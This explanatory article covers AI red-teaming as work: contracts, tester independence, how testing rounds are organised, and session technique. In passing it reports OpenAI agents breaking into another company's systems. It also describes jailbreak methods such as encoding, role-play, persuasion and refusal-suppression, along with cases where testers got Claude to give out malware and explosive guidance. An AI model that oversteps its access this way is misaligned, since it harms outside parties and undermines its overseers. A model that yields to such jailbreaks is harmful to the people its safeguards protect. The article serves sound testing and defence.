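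Gray Swan considers experience as an Arena competitor a plus when hiring, and it has tried to make the contests a regular way of recruiting. In June 2025 it launched Proving Ground, a series of weekly challenges in which each successful break adds to a profile that competitors can show employers. The company said it had already recruited interns from the Arena, as well as the contractors and full-time staff mentioned above.

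Those hires amount to roughly one for every hundred people who entered that spring's contest, although many entrants probably didn't want a job. For people who do want one, the contest may be more useful as a source of public, checkable results, which employers such as Anthropic ask for and testers can't get from confidential work.

### What OpenAI's contracts say

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside organisations that assess its models before release. OpenAI distinguishes these "third-party assessors" from red-teamers, so the terms don't necessarily apply to an individual jailbreaker. The excerpts are still the best public guide to what a developer expects of the outsiders it pays.

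OpenAI defines confidential information broadly, to include anything about the company's business, products or research that the assessor learns through the work, the results of the work, and the terms of the agreement. The definition excludes information that is already public, that the assessor already had, or that came legitimately from someone else. Because the terms are confidential, an assessor bound by the agreement can't reveal what it pays, which is one reason job adverts are the main public evidence on pay.

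Assessors may publish non-commercial research based on their work if OpenAI approves it in writing first. The research must not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's written permission. Anything assessors learn from a model, including its outputs, is confidential until OpenAI releases that version of the model. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit the review to those grounds.

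Assessors must generally keep each piece of information confidential for two years after its disclosure. The main exception is trade secrets, which they must protect for as long as the information remains a trade secret. OpenAI could presumably argue that details of how its safeguards work are trade secrets. The duty does not cover noncommercial research that OpenAI has approved or that comes from the public version of a model, or anything the assessor developed independently without OpenAI's information. Assessors may also disclose what a court or the law requires, but must make reasonable efforts to limit the disclosure.

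One clause in the excerpts requires assessors to get approval before publishing any research based on the work, while another lifts confidentiality from results obtained from a publicly released model. The two are not fully consistent, but they use different words for the parties, so they may come from different contracts. Members of the Red Teaming Network, whose obligations could last indefinitely, may have had less freedom than either clause allows.

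OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, as money, free use of its models or both, and some decline it. OpenAI says the compensation never depends on the results, so an assessor gets the same fee for finding a serious flaw as for finding nothing. Bounty hunters, by contrast, earn money only for findings that qualify.

### Whether paid testers can be independent

Testers' independence matters less when a developer hires them to find faults it wants to fix, because a tester who goes easy on the model is then just doing the job badly. It matters more when the developer uses the results as public evidence of safety. Anthropic did this when it cited thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5's safeguards, some of them by its own staff.

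The central criticism, made in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), is that developers submit to outside evaluation voluntarily and have substantial power over the terms. An assessor who wants access to the next model therefore has a reason to avoid findings that would damage the relationship, even if nobody asks for this. The risk of bad publicity also gives developers a reason to hide problems and assessors a reason to soften their conclusions. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this had happened, especially under a contract like OpenAI's, which makes the assessor's results confidential by default.

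According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who helped to organise the 2023 DEF CON contest, told a workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", which can bias the results. She argued that third parties can test in more depth and more independently. This supports hiring outsiders, but less strongly if the developer can decide what they publish.

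OpenAI replies that confidentiality makes thorough testing possible. Under non-disclosure agreements, it has given assessors early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. It could hardly give these to people who were free to publish them. It also argues that assessors need stable funding, and points to reports on its models by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, all published after OpenAI had reviewed them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) still describes such work as independent.

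The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, makes the narrower claim that third-party assessments can add "methodological independence", which presumably means that assessors bring their own methods. An assessor can be independent in this sense while relying on the developer for money and access. Different methods are valuable because outsiders may look for problems that the developer's staff have missed, but using different methods doesn't resolve the criticism about incentives.

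OpenAI's reply is convincing on why testers need to sign an agreement, but less convincing on publication. A fixed fee removes the financial reward for a favourable result on the current job, but the assessor may still want to be hired again. The published reports show that OpenAI lets some assessors publish, but not whether it has refused others or what an assessor cut to get approval.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates leading models, has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments of their systems, and says it has never taken funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it makes "significant" use of free model access from the companies it evaluates. METR can turn down fees because donors pay its costs, while most individual testers can't afford to, but it still needs a developer's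 permission to test an unreleased model.

A proposal published on Tech Policy Press would have developers pay into a common fund for assessments, so that no company pays its own assessor directly. The Frontier Model Forum would help start the fund with money from its founding members. This would weaken the link between each developer and its assessor, but the industry would still be paying for the assessments and each developer would still control access to its models.

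*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats financial conflicts of interest as manageable through disclosure and recusal, and political or ideological ones as harder to detect. A developer could easily publish who tested a model and on what terms, but recusal would be hard to apply to hired testers because they all have the same financial conflict. The paper also recommends letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, which would stop developers from passing an evaluation by withholding information.

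*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes the proposal that differs most from OpenAI's published terms. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices, with access similar to an employee's, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, the company has to approve the whole publication.

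There have been two small trials. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its agents broke into another company's systems. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. As Charnock and colleagues describe them, these promises cover access but not who controls the final report. They also apply to evaluation organisations, so they would not help an hourly contractor who wants to speak publicly about a serious flaw they found.

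## How a developer organises a round of testing

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024), by Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, divides the work into four steps. Before testing begins, the developer decides which harms to look for and who will look for them, chooses which version of the model they will attack, and prepares instructions and an interface for them. Afterwards, it analyses the results. The paper also describes OpenAI's work with outside testers since 2022, when the company first brought them in to examine its image generator, DALL-E 2.

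### Choosing the threats and the people

OpenAI's own staff make the first decisions because they have seen the early test results and know what the new model is likely to be good at. They begin with threat modelling, which means listing and ranking possible harms. They consider which abilities have probably improved, what went wrong with earlier models and how people are likely to use the new one. Ideally, each area of testing starts with a hypothesis about what the risk is, who might suffer it and who or what would cause it. The outside testers can then narrow the list or add to it.

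OpenAI followed this process for o1, a family of reasoning models it was preparing for release in 2024. According to its paper *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the testing covered resistance to jailbreaks, requests for help in planning real-world attacks, uses in the natural sciences, and broader topics such as the models' ability to do AI research. Scientists examined how well the models could write protocols for biological experiments and how they dealt with laboratory safety. The testing covered both safeguards and capabilities, which OpenAI's 2025 terminology would separate.

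OpenAI chooses testers according to the threats. For GPT-4 it prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. OpenAI also considers testers' age, gender, education, location and languages. It doesn't need testers for every risk, since a familiar one may already have a good benchmark. Ahmad and colleagues find outside testers most useful when a model can do something new, such as hold a spoken conversation, and nobody yet knows what a good benchmark would measure.

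Many of the experts invited to test a model have research or business interests in the same field, and seeing the model months before their competitors could give them an unfair advantage. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't offer a solution.

### Four levels of access

The version of the model that testers receive limits what they can find. Ahmad and colleagues give four examples of levels of access.

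| Version | What testers can learn | What they can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | Which new abilities are emerging, early enough to influence later training | How safe the released product will be, or everything the finished model will be able to do |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals work, and what later training has added to the model's abilities | How safe the released product will be |
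| Unreleased model with safeguards both in the model and around it | Whether outer defences such as classifiers work | Whether account monitoring and enforcement would stop an attacker, since these may still be missing |
| Released product | How the complete system holds up in normal use | What would have gone wrong before the public had access |

Results from the earliest version of a model are hard to interpret. This version hasn't yet had the training that makes a model good at following instructions, so it is awkward to use and often unhelpful. A poor answer may mean that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, or only that it has misunderstood the request. The developer may also need to assign engineers just to make this version available, because it is non-standard.

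Developers have to decide when to test a model. Testing early leaves time to change it, but a later update may make the findings obsolete. Testing the finished product gives accurate findings, but by then users are already exposed to any flaw. Anthropic faced this trade-off with Fable 5.

A developer can give testers several versions of a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the flagship model it released in September, describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received an ordinary pre-release checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. This allowed SecureBio to study both what Astra could do and what it would refuse to do. OpenAI ran its own jailbreak evaluations on the main model without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production, so those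 results measure only the trained refusals, not the odds of jailbreaking the product that customers use.

### When testers get a helpful-only model

Unlike an early model without safeguards, a helpful-only model has had further training, so testers get a usable assistant that doesn't refuse.

Developers use helpful-only models when refusals would hide what they want to measure. In one biology test, OpenAI asked Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical obstacles to creating a biological threat. Astra answered 63% correctly but refused many others. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The expert baseline was 80%, so the test could not show whether Astra knew more or less than the experts. OpenAI had trained the ordinary model to refuse in many of the areas covered by its tests of the most severe biological risks, so it also ran those tests on a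 helpful-only version.

Even a helpful-only model is an imperfect guide to ability, because the extra training may change more than its willingness to answer. When OpenAI asked Astra to predict how mutations would affect a human protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, where 1 is perfect. On a test about which viruses could enter which cells, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, at 0.45 against 0.42. These differences are small and may be noise, but they are a good reason to test both versions.

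By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models that are public or ready for release. It provides helpful-only models when a safety question requires them. OpenAI says this access requires strict security measures, which it updates as models improve, but does not describe them. Secrecy may be justified, since a detailed description could help someone steal a model, but it means outsiders cannot check how good the measures are. OpenAI also offers some assessors "zero-data retention", under which it does not store their test data, though this protects the assessor's methods more than the model.

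OpenAI has published more about how it protects Astra inside the company. It encrypts checkpoints, restricts access to them and monitors every session in which the model can use tools. The monitoring system alerts staff, who can stop the work. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so it now has to guard against the model itself as well as careless or dishonest testers. OpenAI says these controls cover internal development and use, and the rules for outside testers may differ.

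The developer also needs to protect a campaign's results. A jailbreak known to only one tester becomes more dangerous if it leaks before the developer has fixed it, and a helpful-only model's answers may be harmful in themselves. Ahmad and colleagues recommend strictly controlling who sees such information and deciding carefully when to disclose it.

OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its tests instead of attacking the model themselves. Before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make them. The experiments required large-scale training that few outside organisations could afford, so OpenAI ran them itself and spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside reviewers. It changed the final procedure on their advice and explained why it rejected some recommendations. This was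 a sensible use of scarce expertise, but the reviewers depended on experiments that OpenAI had run.

### The brief, the interface and the record

Testers usually receive written instructions. As Ahmad and colleagues describe it, a brief may contain:

- a description of the model or product, including its known abilities and limitations
- an account of the existing safeguards
- directions for using the test interface
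- the risks that the developer most wants examined
- guidance on how to record the results

OpenAI describes the model only "to the extent appropriate", so testers may not learn everything its staff know.

The biggest choice a developer makes in writing a brief is how much freedom to give testers. In open-ended exploration, testers decide for themselves what looks risky. In a structured assignment, the developer specifies the subject, the imagined attacker and the form of the report. A tester might have to pose as a small-time fraudster for the whole session and rate every answer on the same scale. Claru's advert for jailbreakers describes structured work.

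Open-ended exploration is better for finding problems that nobody has anticipated. When OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-4o, a model that can speak, they found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A list of forbidden requests would probably have missed this, because the user hadn't asked for anything forbidden. Structured assignments give results that are easier to count and compare, so they suit risks that the developer already understands. The two methods also work well in sequence. With DALL-E 3, open-ended testing exposed weaknesses involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, and OpenAI then built narrower tests for some of these areas.

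The interface also affects how testers work. Testers with API access, which connects their software directly to the model, can send large numbers of prompts automatically but need some technical skill. Those using the ordinary product see what a customer would see. OpenAI also uses feedback platforms that display several answers side by side, with set questions about them. A chat window like ChatGPT's encourages people to explore, while a data-labelling screen steers them towards specific tasks and produces tidier data.

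For each finding, testers usually record the prompt and the answer, or the whole conversation, along with the type of harm and its severity. OpenAI may also ask them to explain the severity rating, which helps staff who don't know the subject. Findings are harder to record when the model is an agent, because the harm may come from a series of actions across several programs rather than from a single reply.

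OpenAI's staff then review the records and decide whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, they may write a new policy or change how they want the model to behave. They can also turn good examples into automated tests for later models. Ahmad and colleagues accept that outside testers and the developer may disagree about what is acceptable. In the process they describe, the developer settles the disagreement. They also call for outsiders to set risk thresholds and for ways to hold developers accountable for the risks that testers find.

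### What developers disclose about the testing

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish which versions people tested and when, what subjects they covered, what backgrounds they had, and which examples influenced its decisions. This would be more useful than a headcount, because ten specialists testing a helpful-only model and a hundred volunteers testing the finished product do very different jobs.

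OpenAI names at least four outside organisations that tested Astra: SecureBio, Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, which tested the model's cyber capabilities. Some of this testing reused earlier attacks instead of having people attack the model live. Gray Swan took 1,810 attacks that contestants had written for its 2026 prompt-injection contests and ran them against a version of Astra with safeguards, so it didn't need to assemble a new team. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios on average, compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

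The AI Security Institute ran four evaluations of how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning. It could not complete the tests in which Astra would act as an agent, and it warned that limited testing time had made its analysis less thorough. Disclosing these limits is more informative than citing thousands of hours of testing, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, because a total of hours shows the scale of the effort but not which tests had to be left out.

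### How Microsoft does it

OpenAI's paper is mainly about using outside experts to test new models. Microsoft has had an internal AI red team since 2018, and much of the team's work involves products built around a model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were "copilots", Microsoft's term for its AI assistants.

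About three quarters of the products were therefore not bare models. The same model can pose different risks in different products. A successful jailbreak may only embarrass the maker of a poetry app, while the same jailbreak in an assistant that can read a company's email could expose confidential messages. Microsoft's red team starts by asking what harm a product could do and then looks for ways to cause it. This approach is close to OpenAI's threat modelling, and it discourages testers from spending days on a clever technique that would do no harm.

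Microsoft's red team looks for risks, and the product team, which knows the code and controls the release, develops the fixes. The red team attacks the product again after each round of repairs, in what Bullwinkel and colleagues call "break-fix" cycles. A single campaign can't include this retesting, and Ahmad and colleagues concede that its findings may no longer apply once the model changes. Like OpenAI, Microsoft brings in outside experts when its own staff lack the necessary knowledge. Microsoft calls red-teaming the first step, after which other teams measure and manage the risks.

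The break-fix cycle depends on product teams being willing to make the repairs. Microsoft and OpenAI employees wrote these two accounts of their own companies, so the accounts are good sources on how the process should work but weaker on how often product teams refuse a fix or release a product anyway.

### Whether anyone acts on the findings

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) gives a less flattering account. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, the first two of which were used to refine the questions. Of the other 15 people, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent red-teaming firms and two had taken part in government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience.

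Testing often came late in development. Eleven participants described red-teaming that started only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before public release. By then a serious finding could mean an expensive redesign and a missed launch date, so managers had a reason not to want one. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that they should let the defending blue team win to avoid trouble later.

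Another tester worked on weather-prediction software. His team paused the sensors that supplied data to the AI system and generated false disaster reports. The leaders at first thought the invented disasters might make good social media promotion. When they understood what the attack meant, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not fix it. Both testers did outsourced work, so their stories are especially relevant to whether a paid outsider can deliver bad news.

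Some organisations welcomed testing only within narrow limits. One expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people divided up a keyword list and discussed only the terms on it. These are extreme forms of structured assignment, and they can't reveal a harm that isn't on the list. An engineer at an e-commerce company explained the motive. Her company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in the industry on AI safety, because not being the worst would be enough to escape the regulators' attention.

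One participant said that testers who worked closely with developers and knew how they had trained a model tended to attack it in the ways the developers expected. This is a reason to limit the detail about safeguards in a brief, although testers who know nothing about them may waste time rediscovering old weaknesses. Another participant's manager told him to use his imagination and avoid strategies published online, on the assumption that engineers would have blocked them. That assumption is risky, since FAR.AI's attacks on leading models in 2026 exploited only known types of weakness.

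Red teams also tended to have little power. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Some participants also proposed fixes for the problems they found. One described reporting where the faults were and how to fix them, which suggests that findings reached the people responsible in at least some companies.

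Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams from the start of development, when changes are cheaper and criticism is less likely to disrupt the schedule. They also want testers to learn more about the people they are supposed to protect, because participants were vague about who those people were. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the study can't show how well they would work or how common the problems are, because it is small, relies on participants' own accounts and recruited some participants through others. Its definition of "red-teaming" also includes attacks on ordinary software. One interviewee thought that market leaders such as Microsoft and Baidu were better able to take security seriously than companies trying to catch up, so the findings may apply less to the largest developers. Even at those companies, early testing would help only if the red team's findings could delay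 a release.

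## What a tester does in a session

A tester usually works by typing to a model, reading the reply and deciding what to try next. Most paid testers sign non-disclosure agreements, so the best accounts come from hobbyists, contest winners and security firms that publicise their own successes. They may be more skilled than most testers, or keener to be noticed, but they describe similar routines.

### The working loop

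The tester starts with the brief, which names the target and the harms to look for. A clear goal makes the work easier. One hobbyist told Inie and colleagues that much of the difficulty was knowing what to attempt, and that once he had a goal he was "full of ideas".

Next, the tester finds out what the model will and won't do. Joey Melo, the penetration tester who won Pangea's contest and then joined the company, told SecurityWeek that he begins by asking a bot what its role is and how it can help. He then asks for things it ought to refuse and looks at the reason it gives. Sometimes the bot can't answer because it doesn't know the subject, so there may be no safeguard to get past. If it declines because the subject is illegal, Melo changes the context of the question to see whether the answer changes.

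The tester uses the refusals to guess what is blocking the request. It could be the model's training, a classifier, or the system prompt (the instructions a company gives a model before the conversation starts). These fail in different ways, so a good guess saves time. A refusal that varies with the question suggests that the model itself is refusing, whereas an identical error message every time suggests a classifier. In IT Brew's *Cybersecurity tester Joey Melo wants to break your AI with a prompt* (2025), Melo says that classifiers make his job harder. They score an input against categories such as self-harm or biochemical weapons and estimate whether the user is dangerous or just curious.

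The tester then tries an approach and reads the reply for clues about what to change next, such as a partial answer or an unexpected warning. Changing one thing at a time helps, because a tester who changes the wording, the setting and the language at once won't know which change worked. Melo called his month on the Pangea contest a "constant loop" of attempts and research. Each of the contest's virtual rooms hid a password, and the protections grew stronger as he advanced.

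An attack has no obvious end point. Most of the non-professionals in Inie and colleagues' study estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and they stopped when the output seemed good enough. A paid tester still has several tasks to do at that point.

One way to check a successful jailbreak is to repeat it in a clean session, a new conversation with no history. A model's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so a jailbreak may rely on something the tester typed an hour ago and has forgotten. One interviewee complained that once a model had put werewolves in a story, the only remedy was to go back to a point before they appeared. A model's output is also partly random, so a prompt can succeed once and then fail. Another interviewee described people who ran one prompt 100 times, got 12 toxic replies and concluded that the model was "12%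 toxic". That figure applies only to that prompt, but it is more informative than a screenshot of a single success.

The tester also tries the technique on other requests, other kinds of harm and perhaps other languages, to see whether the jailbreak is narrow or closer to universal. One interviewee worked from a kind of spreadsheet, with personal attributes such as ethnicity and age along one side and methods of attack along the other, to see where a model was most likely to fail.

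Finally, the tester writes up the results. A useful record includes the prompts and replies, the model version, and how many attempts succeeded and failed. Most hobbyists had no system for tracking their prompts or the replies, though many felt they should have one. One kept notes in a "jumbled mess" of documents and in his head. A paid tester needs better records because the developer has to reproduce the jailbreak before fixing it.

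### The families of techniques

Inie and colleagues sorted the methods their interviewees described into 35 techniques, which they grouped into 12 strategies and five families:

- **Language:** the tester changes the form of a request, for example by encoding it, writing it as computer code or altering its tone.
- **Rhetoric:** the tester borrows from human persuasion, using distraction, gradual escalation or questions that seem naive.
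- **Possible worlds:** the tester describes an imaginary place, or an imaginary computer, where the usual rules don't apply.
- **Fictionalising:** the tester uses a familiar genre or character, such as a poem, a game or a role for the model to play.
- **Stratagems:** the tester takes advantage of how the software works, for example by regenerating a reply, making the output more random or asking the model itself for suggestions.

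The families overlap, and one technique appears under two strategies. Inie and colleagues wanted to map what people did, so they did not measure how often each technique worked.

The catalogue describes what people were doing in December 2022 and January 2023, before developers had built their current safeguards. Inie and colleagues warn that many of the techniques no longer work on the most popular models, partly because the people who found them shared them so openly. They add that individual techniques go out of date sooner than the broader strategies. One interviewee predicted that attacks relying on real ambiguity about what is appropriate would keep working longer than blunt orders to ignore the rules. Melo's experience supports this, since he now relies on elaborate changes of context instead.

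### Why persuasion works on a model

The standard explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes that safety training fails in two ways: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

A model is first trained to continue text in a likely way, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These are competing objectives, and a tester can write a request so that refusing it would conflict with the other two. For example, the tester might add a harmless-looking instruction about how the reply should begin. The model follows it because its training penalised refusing harmless instructions. After a cooperative opening, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation, so the model tends to answer the request.

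Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. Without any attack, GPT-4 answered 3% of them. It answered 22% when instructed to open its reply eagerly, but only 6% when instructed to open with a plain greeting. Another attack gave the model rules that barred the usual phrases of a refusal. It succeeded on 25% of the requests, and a version with the rules reversed never succeeded. These comparisons are good evidence that the model was responding to the content of the instructions and not just to an odd prompt.

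Mismatched generalisation occurs because a model's general training covers far more material than its safety training, so the model may understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues encoded requests in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 could read Base64 and answered 34% of the requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand them.

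Combining simple attacks worked much better than using them separately. The best combination succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests to GPT-4, and at least one attack worked on every request for both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. To check that they hadn't tailored the attacks to these requests, Wei and colleagues tried their three best attacks on 317 new requests. At least one succeeded on 96% of them with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

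Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to. It even refused a harmless request framed as role-play, but it was still vulnerable to other kinds of attack. A tester who gets such a firm refusal may have found a kind of attack that the developer has already worked hard to block, and may do better with another kind.

All these models are obsolete, and the success rates don't apply to current ones. The rates also count any on-topic answer, accurate or not. The explanation has held up better than the success rates. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve either problem, because the conflict between aims comes from how developers train models and each new ability needs its own safety training. The AI Security Institute's later finding that capability and robustness are almost uncorrelated fits this argument. Wei and colleagues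 also argued that a classifier has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, because it can't block a request it can't interpret.

Their evidence was indirect because they could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two failures a "prominent hypothesis" and says the reasons safeguards fail are "insufficiently understood". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims experimental support for mismatched generalisation, using attacks that combine techniques a model can resist one at a time. The two failures are also hard to separate because many attacks probably exploit both.

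Wei and colleagues left open how well long conversations would work as jailbreaks. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) argues that they exploit both failures, because the model keeps following the user's instructions from one turn to the next and its safety training included few long dialogues. Developers have had time to add more long dialogues since then, so the second reason may be weaker now.

This also helps explain why ordinary persuasion works. A model learns from human writing, in which people often give in to flattery, authority or repeated requests. It is therefore likely to continue such a conversation by giving in, and safety training has to counteract this in every form it takes. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, researchers including Robert Cialdini, a psychologist known for his work on influence, held 126,000 conversations with GPT-5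 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Lennart Meincke, who led the research, said people could get past the models' protections with "basic persuasion techniques". All three are their developers' smaller models, so the result may not apply fully to the best-defended ones.

### Manipulating a model and manipulating a person

Many testers describe their work as social engineering, the security term for tricking people into giving up information or access. In *Emergent Architectural Leakage in Frontier Models* (2026), a tester at the security firm SpecterOps says he asked Claude about itself and used no sophisticated exploit. He relied on his experience of social engineering and on the model's sycophancy, its tendency to please the user. Kevin Zwaan, a hacker who got Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help write malware, compared himself to an intelligence officer recruiting someone from the other side,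 according to Techzine's *Anthropic Claude hacked*.

The most widely reported recent case comes from Mindgard, one of the smaller red-teaming firms. Punto Informatico's *Claude spiega come costruire esplosivi* describes a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 6 February 2026. The testers began by asking whether the model had a list of forbidden words. Claude denied having one, but they got a list by using reverse psychology. After more pressure of this kind, they obtained code for malware, a guide to harassing someone online and instructions for making an explosive. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said the firm reported the problem to Anthropic on 17 April and published when it got no answer. These are Mindgard's own claims, and the firm benefits from alarming results because it sells this kind of testing.

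Comparing models with people gives testers ideas. Someone who knows how con artists build trust, or how a salesperson turns a small agreement into a larger one, already has approaches to try. The comparison also explains why people with no technical background can succeed.

The comparison with questioning a person is less reliable as an explanation of what the model is doing. A person who denies having a list and then hands one over under pressure has probably revealed a secret, but a model may have no list and generate a plausible one because it fits the conversation. The same caution applies to Claude's description of its own architecture to the SpecterOps tester, since a model can produce a fluent but wrong account of its inner workings. Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed got round this problem by writing the system prompt themselves in a test setup, so they knew the secret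 and could tell whether the model had leaked it.

A chatbot without memory of earlier sessions also starts each one afresh, whereas a person who has seen through a trick will be on guard the next day. The tester can therefore use the same approach a hundred times, changing one word each time, which a con artist couldn't do with one person. Some techniques that have worked on models would fail on people, such as making a request in code, which would make a human clerk more suspicious.

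The psychological vocabulary can also mislead testers about how long an effect lasts. Zwaan says that what a model learns during a conversation can amount to "unlearning of safety protocols", but an ordinary conversation doesn't change the model's internal numbers. The earlier messages make a different reply more likely, and the effect ends with the session. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees preferred to talk about magic, with prompts as spells and models as demons, because it reminded him that he was "messing around with things you don't understand". That attitude is sensible as long as the tester still runs the controls.

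### A worked session

A hypothetical stationery shop, Larch Lane, has a chat assistant on its website. The owner has instructed the assistant never to discuss glitter. The shop hires a tester to find out whether customers can get the assistant to break this rule.

The tester starts with ordinary questions about pens and delivery, which the assistant answers. She then asks about glitter, and the assistant declines and offers to help with coloured inks. This could mean that it has a rule about glitter, or only that the shop doesn't sell any. So she asks about sequins, which the shop doesn't sell. The assistant explains that they aren't in stock and suggests a craft shop. Since it answered a question about something the shop doesn't sell, a rule is the better explanation for the refusal.

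Her first guess is that a filter blocks the word "glitter". To test this, she describes glitter without naming it, and the assistant declines again. A simple word filter wouldn't have caught the description, so she drops the idea.

She now considers the assistant's main job, which is to help customers plan what they need. A good answer to some requests would normally include glitter. If the rule has less influence than the assistant's tendency to answer completely, the assistant may mention glitter even if she doesn't. She asks for a list of supplies for a children's craft afternoon, and the list includes glitter, with advice on cleaning it up.

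This is a success, but so far it has happened only once, at the end of a conversation that was already about glitter. She runs each request in ten clean sessions and writes down the results.

| Request | Times the assistant discussed glitter | Tester's note |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0 of 10 | Rule holds |
| Description without the word | 0 of 10 | Unlikely to be a simple word filter |
| Supplies for a children's craft afternoon | 6 of 10 | Assistant brings up glitter itself |
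| Supplies for making greeting cards | 4 of 10 | Same problem without children |
| Supplies for a letter-writing evening | 0 of 10 | Control: a list alone isn't enough |

In one of the greeting-card sessions, the assistant recommended "sparkly card". The brief doesn't cover this, so the tester records it separately and leaves it out of the four successes. Counting it would make her result look better but give the owner a less accurate idea of the problem.

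She reports that the assistant follows the rule when a customer asks about glitter but often breaks it when glitter is a normal part of the task. She offers two possible reasons. The instruction to be helpful may be outweighing the rule, which would resemble competing objectives. Or the assistant may apply the rule to questions but not extend it to lists, which would be closer to mismatched generalisation. She notes that ten sessions per request are too few to decide between them. She recommends that the shop check supply lists as well as answers to questions, then rerun the same five tests.

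Nobody would pay much for this finding, but a tester working on a serious harm would reason in much the same way. It would matter more, though, to judge correctly whether the answer was right and to decide who should see the notes.

### Which skills matter

Testers talk about ingenuity more than any other skill. Melo told SecurityWeek that there are infinitely many ways to jailbreak a model, "limited only by the creativity of the attackers". In practice, much of this creativity goes into guessing why the last attempt failed. *Jailbroken* found that combinations of simple techniques did better than any single one, which suggests that a tester doesn't always need an original idea. Experienced testers also rely on intuition. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees said that a lot of the work was making "snap judgments" about which techniques would succeed.

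A good command of language helps a tester. Mindgard describes Jim Nightingale, a member of the team behind the Claude test, as a content writer and former academic. Several of the early hobbyists found that small differences in tone mattered. One wrote to models as a professor would write to a student, with correct spelling and no small talk. Knowing a second language also helps, since safety training may cover some languages less well than others.

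Patience matters at least as much. Zwaan's attack on Claude took about eight hours and a conversation of 19,000 words. Melo, who calls himself "quite obsessive", later completed all 39 challenges in another competition, HackAPrompt 2.0. These examples come from people who succeeded. Others may have spent eight hours on a model without success, but journalists rarely interview them.

Subject knowledge helps a tester understand an answer more than it helps them get one. Melo told IT Brew that plain language had made hacking more accessible, but that experienced hackers still have an advantage because they know what impact a flaw could have. Anthropic's cyber rules for Claude Fable 5 prohibit some techniques that defenders regularly use, such as evading security software, and many of the activities in the rules' high-risk "dual use" category are part of an ordinary authorised security test.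 A tester who knows nothing about security could easily report routine work as a serious break, or overlook a dangerous answer because it looked dull.

Coding is the least necessary skill for finding a first jailbreak in a chatbot. It becomes important when the tester has to run an attack hundreds of times, build a test setup or work on an agent, which is why the developers ask for it in their job adverts.

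Patience and skill with language probably matter most for getting a chatbot to break a rule. Making the result useful to a developer depends more on subject knowledge and careful records. This is a judgement from individual accounts, since nobody seems to have measured the skills separately.

### When the target is an agent

An agent can do harm without saying anything objectionable, so the tester has to watch what it does, which changes nearly every step of the testing loop.

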